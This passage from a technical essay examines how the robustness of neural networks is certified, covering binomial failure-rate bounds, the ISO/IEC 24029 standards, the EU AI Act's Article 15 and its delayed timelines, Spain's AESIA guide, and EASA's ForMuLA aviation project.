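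Hoeffding's inequality is especially wasteful here because it makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. A simpler test draws an image, applies one random change, and checks whether the network gets it right. If it never fails, the binomial distribution gives a much better bound:

| Images tested, no failures | Upper bound from Hoeffding | Upper bound from the binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 4.5% |
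| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.046% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.00046% |

The binomial test still needs about 4.6 billion independent images with no failures to show a failure rate below 10^-9. Measuring each image more precisely doesn't reduce the number of images needed. If the network always fails on one kind of image that makes up one in every hundred million, its failure rate is ten times the limit, but a sample of a million images would almost certainly include none of that kind.

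Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and might lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough. With a limit of 10^-9, a test based on the inequality would reject every network, including a perfect one.

Restricting the test to correctly classified images is even more worrying for a braking system. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in an unaltered photograph, gRoMA excludes that photograph, so the test leaves out the most obvious way the system could kill someone. The test also uses only images that contain a pedestrian, so it doesn't measure how often the car would brake for no reason.

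Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept, but it contains no trained network, no images and no measured failure rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case, which involves much more. SMIRK is also an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, but it exists only in simulation and is meant only for rural roads. The safety case for its machine-learning component has the 34 parts prescribed by AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning. Even so, SMIRK's developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

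Levy and Perl acknowledge other weaknesses. Industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA. Random draws can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. The authority might choose a set of changes that omits the real hazards, and the certificate becomes invalid if conditions on the road change.

A limit that developers could test would probably have to come from a fault tree. The aviation limit applies to a dangerous failure of the aircraft, and individual parts can fail much more often. Levy and Katz mention jet engines, which occasionally fail and whose failure rate is one input to the safety analysis of the whole system.

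Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 10^-9 misses per hour then allows it to miss one pedestrian in a million such encounters. If the car uses a radar and a camera that fail independently, and the radar misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the camera may also miss one in a thousand. About 4,600 varied encounters without a miss would support, with 99% confidence, the claim that the camera misses no more than that. The independence assumption is the weak point because heavy rain could blind both sensors at once. The developer would have to test for that separately.

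## What standards and regulators ask for

Levy and Perl's proposal needs a public authority to decide how many failures are tolerable, but the official documents on robustness mostly leave that decision to the developer. Of the documents in this section, only the EU AI Act is law, and its robustness requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rest are voluntary standards, drafts and guidance.

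### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. Companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation.

Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that describes existing methods and contains no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a "level of performance under any circumstances," which no useful classifier could literally do. It groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical, and the empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement. It acknowledges that each method measures only part of robustness.

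Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, including the verifiers described earlier. It defines four properties:

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes | A slightly rotated photograph of a car is still labelled "car" |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input changes | A predicted temperature moves by no more than 1 degree |
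| Relevance | Which parts of the input influence the output most | The wheels matter most for recognising a vehicle |
| Reachability | Which states a system can get into over many steps | An aircraft never reaches a collision |

A robustness certificate proves that a single prediction is stable. A developer can check whether the output stays constant within a fixed limit, as a certificate at 8/255 establishes, or look for the largest region in which it stays constant, which corresponds to the robust radius. ISO's example of local robustness starts from a correctly classified photograph, so it is an example of astuteness, which requires a prediction to be correct as well as stable. A certificate for a wrong label would not meet it.

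ISO warns that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset." A stability criterion has to hold throughout a stated domain of inputs, not just on a set of examples. The definitions set no numeric threshold and no minimum size for the domain, so a developer could choose a tiny domain but would have to state it. Networks can be compared only on the same task, domain and objective, which would rule out ranking a network certified at an L2 radius of 36/255 against one certified at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

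Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June. The text that ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 requires the organisation to set most thresholds before the assessment and justify them, but it supplies no numbers. The rule depends on the method:

| Method | What the organisation compares with its threshold |
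|---|---|
| Performance on normal and altered data | The drop in performance |
| Tests with a known change, such as typing errors | The share of tests failed |
| Rare-event simulation | The probability that a change violates the robustness property |
| Lipschitz estimates from extreme value theory | Nothing, because the method should only compare models |
| Curvature of the network's output | Nothing, for the same reason |

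The fourth row covers scores like CLEVER. The draft recommends against using them "in isolation as an absolute assessment," which is how DiLuoffo and Michalson's trust rating would use them.

The third row is the local failure probability. One of the draft's two examples is Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting method. The draft treats a network as robust if this probability is below a critical level, but it doesn't require an upper confidence bound. A network could therefore pass at a critical level of 0.1% after 1,000 draws without a failure, even though those draws only support an upper bound of 0.3%.

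The draft also suggests that low entropy, which means the network is confident in its answers, is a sign of robustness. But doubling the toy network's scores would lower the entropy without making any prediction more robust.

Another weakness is that an organisation that sets no threshold when it plans the system can set one during development, after a baseline evaluation. It would then choose the limit already knowing something about its own results, which is what Levy and Perl wanted to prevent. The draft covers rounding more carefully. It recommends a new statistical assessment when a network moves to different hardware or software, and the assessment has to consider changes in the order of operations.

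### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the insurer in the earlier examples might well have to comply.

The robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reprints Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate," against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

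The law therefore puts accidental changes under robustness and deliberate ones mainly under cybersecurity. A local failure probability could be evidence of compliance with paragraph 4, and a worst-case certificate could be evidence of compliance with paragraph 5. The article mentions neither, and it doesn't define an "appropriate level." *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the article for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptable limits. Under paragraph 2, the European Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

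The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed them. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the obligations. High-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

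### The European robustness standard starts again

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and robustness is item 7 of that request, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

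The standard for this item was to be prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards institute DIN, described the standard as covering accuracy and robustness. When AESIA revised its guide that December, it still expected the standard to be the foundation for assessing both.

That plan has changed. DIN now lists a draft of prEN 18229-2, dated January 2027, that is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but is described as being about transparency. StandICT.eu already titles it "Transparency." Two new projects began on 4 August 2026, DIN's part 4 on accuracy and part 5 on robustness. The robustness material has evidently moved to part 5, which started only 16 months before the first high-risk systems have to comply.

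A separate draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the version sent to the national standards bodies for comment in May. According to DIN, it contains objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies had already adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work. One result is EN 18286, a quality management standard that a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as published. For robustness, Europe has so far adopted part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), but this is still a technical report and sets no requirements.

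### The Spanish guide

Until the standards are ready, companies can use guidance such as AESIA's guide, which came from a Spanish pilot scheme where companies tested the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

AESIA adopts ISO's four properties and its distinction between local and global robustness, but goes further than ISO by recommending that developers of high-risk systems verify both kinds of robustness, as far as the state of the art allows. It considers the two equally important for these systems. It repeats ISO's warning that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs, then suggests that developers can overcome this limit by running many more local tests. More tests will find more weak points, but they don't remove the limit.

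One of the guide's examples is a system that helps the police detect false crime reports. The developer selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks how the output changes. This is a local test with random changes, much like the one Levy and colleagues ran on sentences, but the example doesn't specify how many variants to test or how many changed answers to tolerate.

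The equal numbers of true and false reports also matter if the developer averages the results. Suppose the changes alter the answer for 1% of variants of true reports and 5% of variants of false ones. The average over the balanced sample is 3%, but if only one report in 20 is false in practice, the rate in use would be 1.2%.

Other parts of the guide have little to do with robustness at single inputs. The robustness metrics in its annex include Cohen's kappa, the confusion matrix and the ROC curve, which summarise how well a classifier does on a whole dataset. They can reveal a loss of robustness only if the developer recomputes them on changed inputs. A section called "Certification of model robustness" recommends considering the Hippocratic License and RAIL, which are software licences that restrict harmful uses but provide no evidence that a prediction is stable.

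### What EASA and Collins Aerospace verified

Aviation regulators have looked at formal proofs in more detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), which reported in April 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that a developer has properly managed the data, training and testing of a machine-learning system.

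EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the report, describes the test case as a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error wouldn't directly affect the controls of an aircraft in flight. The network returns a number instead of a label, so stability here means that small changes in the input move the estimate by no more than a stated amount.

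Cofer (2023), in slides from Collins, lists three properties the team checked: stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, the estimated remaining life shouldn't increase when a measure of wear goes up. To make the proofs manageable, engineers replaced properties of the whole input domain with local versions around the points in the test data, which leaves the properties unproved for inputs in between.

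Local proofs were only part of the evidence. The team also used statistical methods to check data quality, and it verified intended behaviour as well as stability. In a report on the evidence needed for machine-learned aircraft components, NASA (2024) also treats checking formal properties as one item among many.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet some of its certification objectives, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks and more kinds of application. Verifiers have since improved, as the ACAS Xu results show, but Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification "an open problem" in 2026.

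### Where the aviation rules stand

The objectives come from EASA's concept paper, a guidance document. Its second issue covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. A third issue was out for comment by June 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who work at Airbus, write that aviation guidance advocates formal methods as a "means of compliance," a way for an applicant to show that it meets a requirement. Formal methods are not compulsory, and EASA notes that the ForMuLA report recommends no specific method or tool. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later research project that used the ForMuLA results, describes practicable means of compliance as a subject for further research. EASA reports that the project's three test cases were ACAS Xu, transcribing air traffic control conversations,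 and inspecting aircraft with cameras. In the last two, the inputs are much larger and proofs are much harder.

The industry is also writing its own standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. Kirov's 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, described it as "currently being developed." Such standards usually become important when regulators accept them as a means of compliance.

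### How specific should a standard be?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't settle how to assess robustness, because the answer depends on what has to stay stable and which changes the system will meet. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it rejects some harmless ones. A shop trying to detect thieves may prefer the opposite balance, accepting false alarms in order to miss fewer thieves. The relevant changes also differ, since adversarial attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but perhaps not for a researcher forecasting the spread of a virus.

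They trace these differences to the use, the data and the type of model. Without more specific guidance, they argue, companies have to interpret the law for themselves and may choose tests arbitrarily. They doubted that ISO's part 3 would be detailed enough to prevent this, and the draft that appeared soon afterwards largely confirms their doubt. Under its rules, one insurer could tolerate changed decisions for 1% of scanning errors and another for 5%. If each insurer justified its limit in advance and met it, both systems would count as robust.

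General standards give developers and auditors a common vocabulary, and rules such as setting a threshold before testing make sense in any industry. But a general standard that fixed one epsilon for everyone would do harm, because a limit that suits photographs can be meaningless for an application form. Writing a separate standard for every use would take years, and many companies would have nothing to follow in the meantime. The original plan for prEN 18229-2 tried to address both problems by combining general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular applications.

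Tamponi and colleagues also propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for particular domains that identify the relevant risks and recommend tests. The Commission's request for standards also allows for sector-specific requirements where appropriate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should choose the changes and thresholds. A company knows its system best but has an interest in a test it can pass, so there is a good case for letting a sector body or regulator set at least the minimum for high-risk uses.

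Standards for particular domains would go out of date faster than general ones. Tamponi and colleagues therefore suggest a public collection of methods and benchmarks that companies can add to as the technology changes. This would help standards keep up with research, but someone independent would have to review the entries, or companies could end up setting the tests for their own systems.
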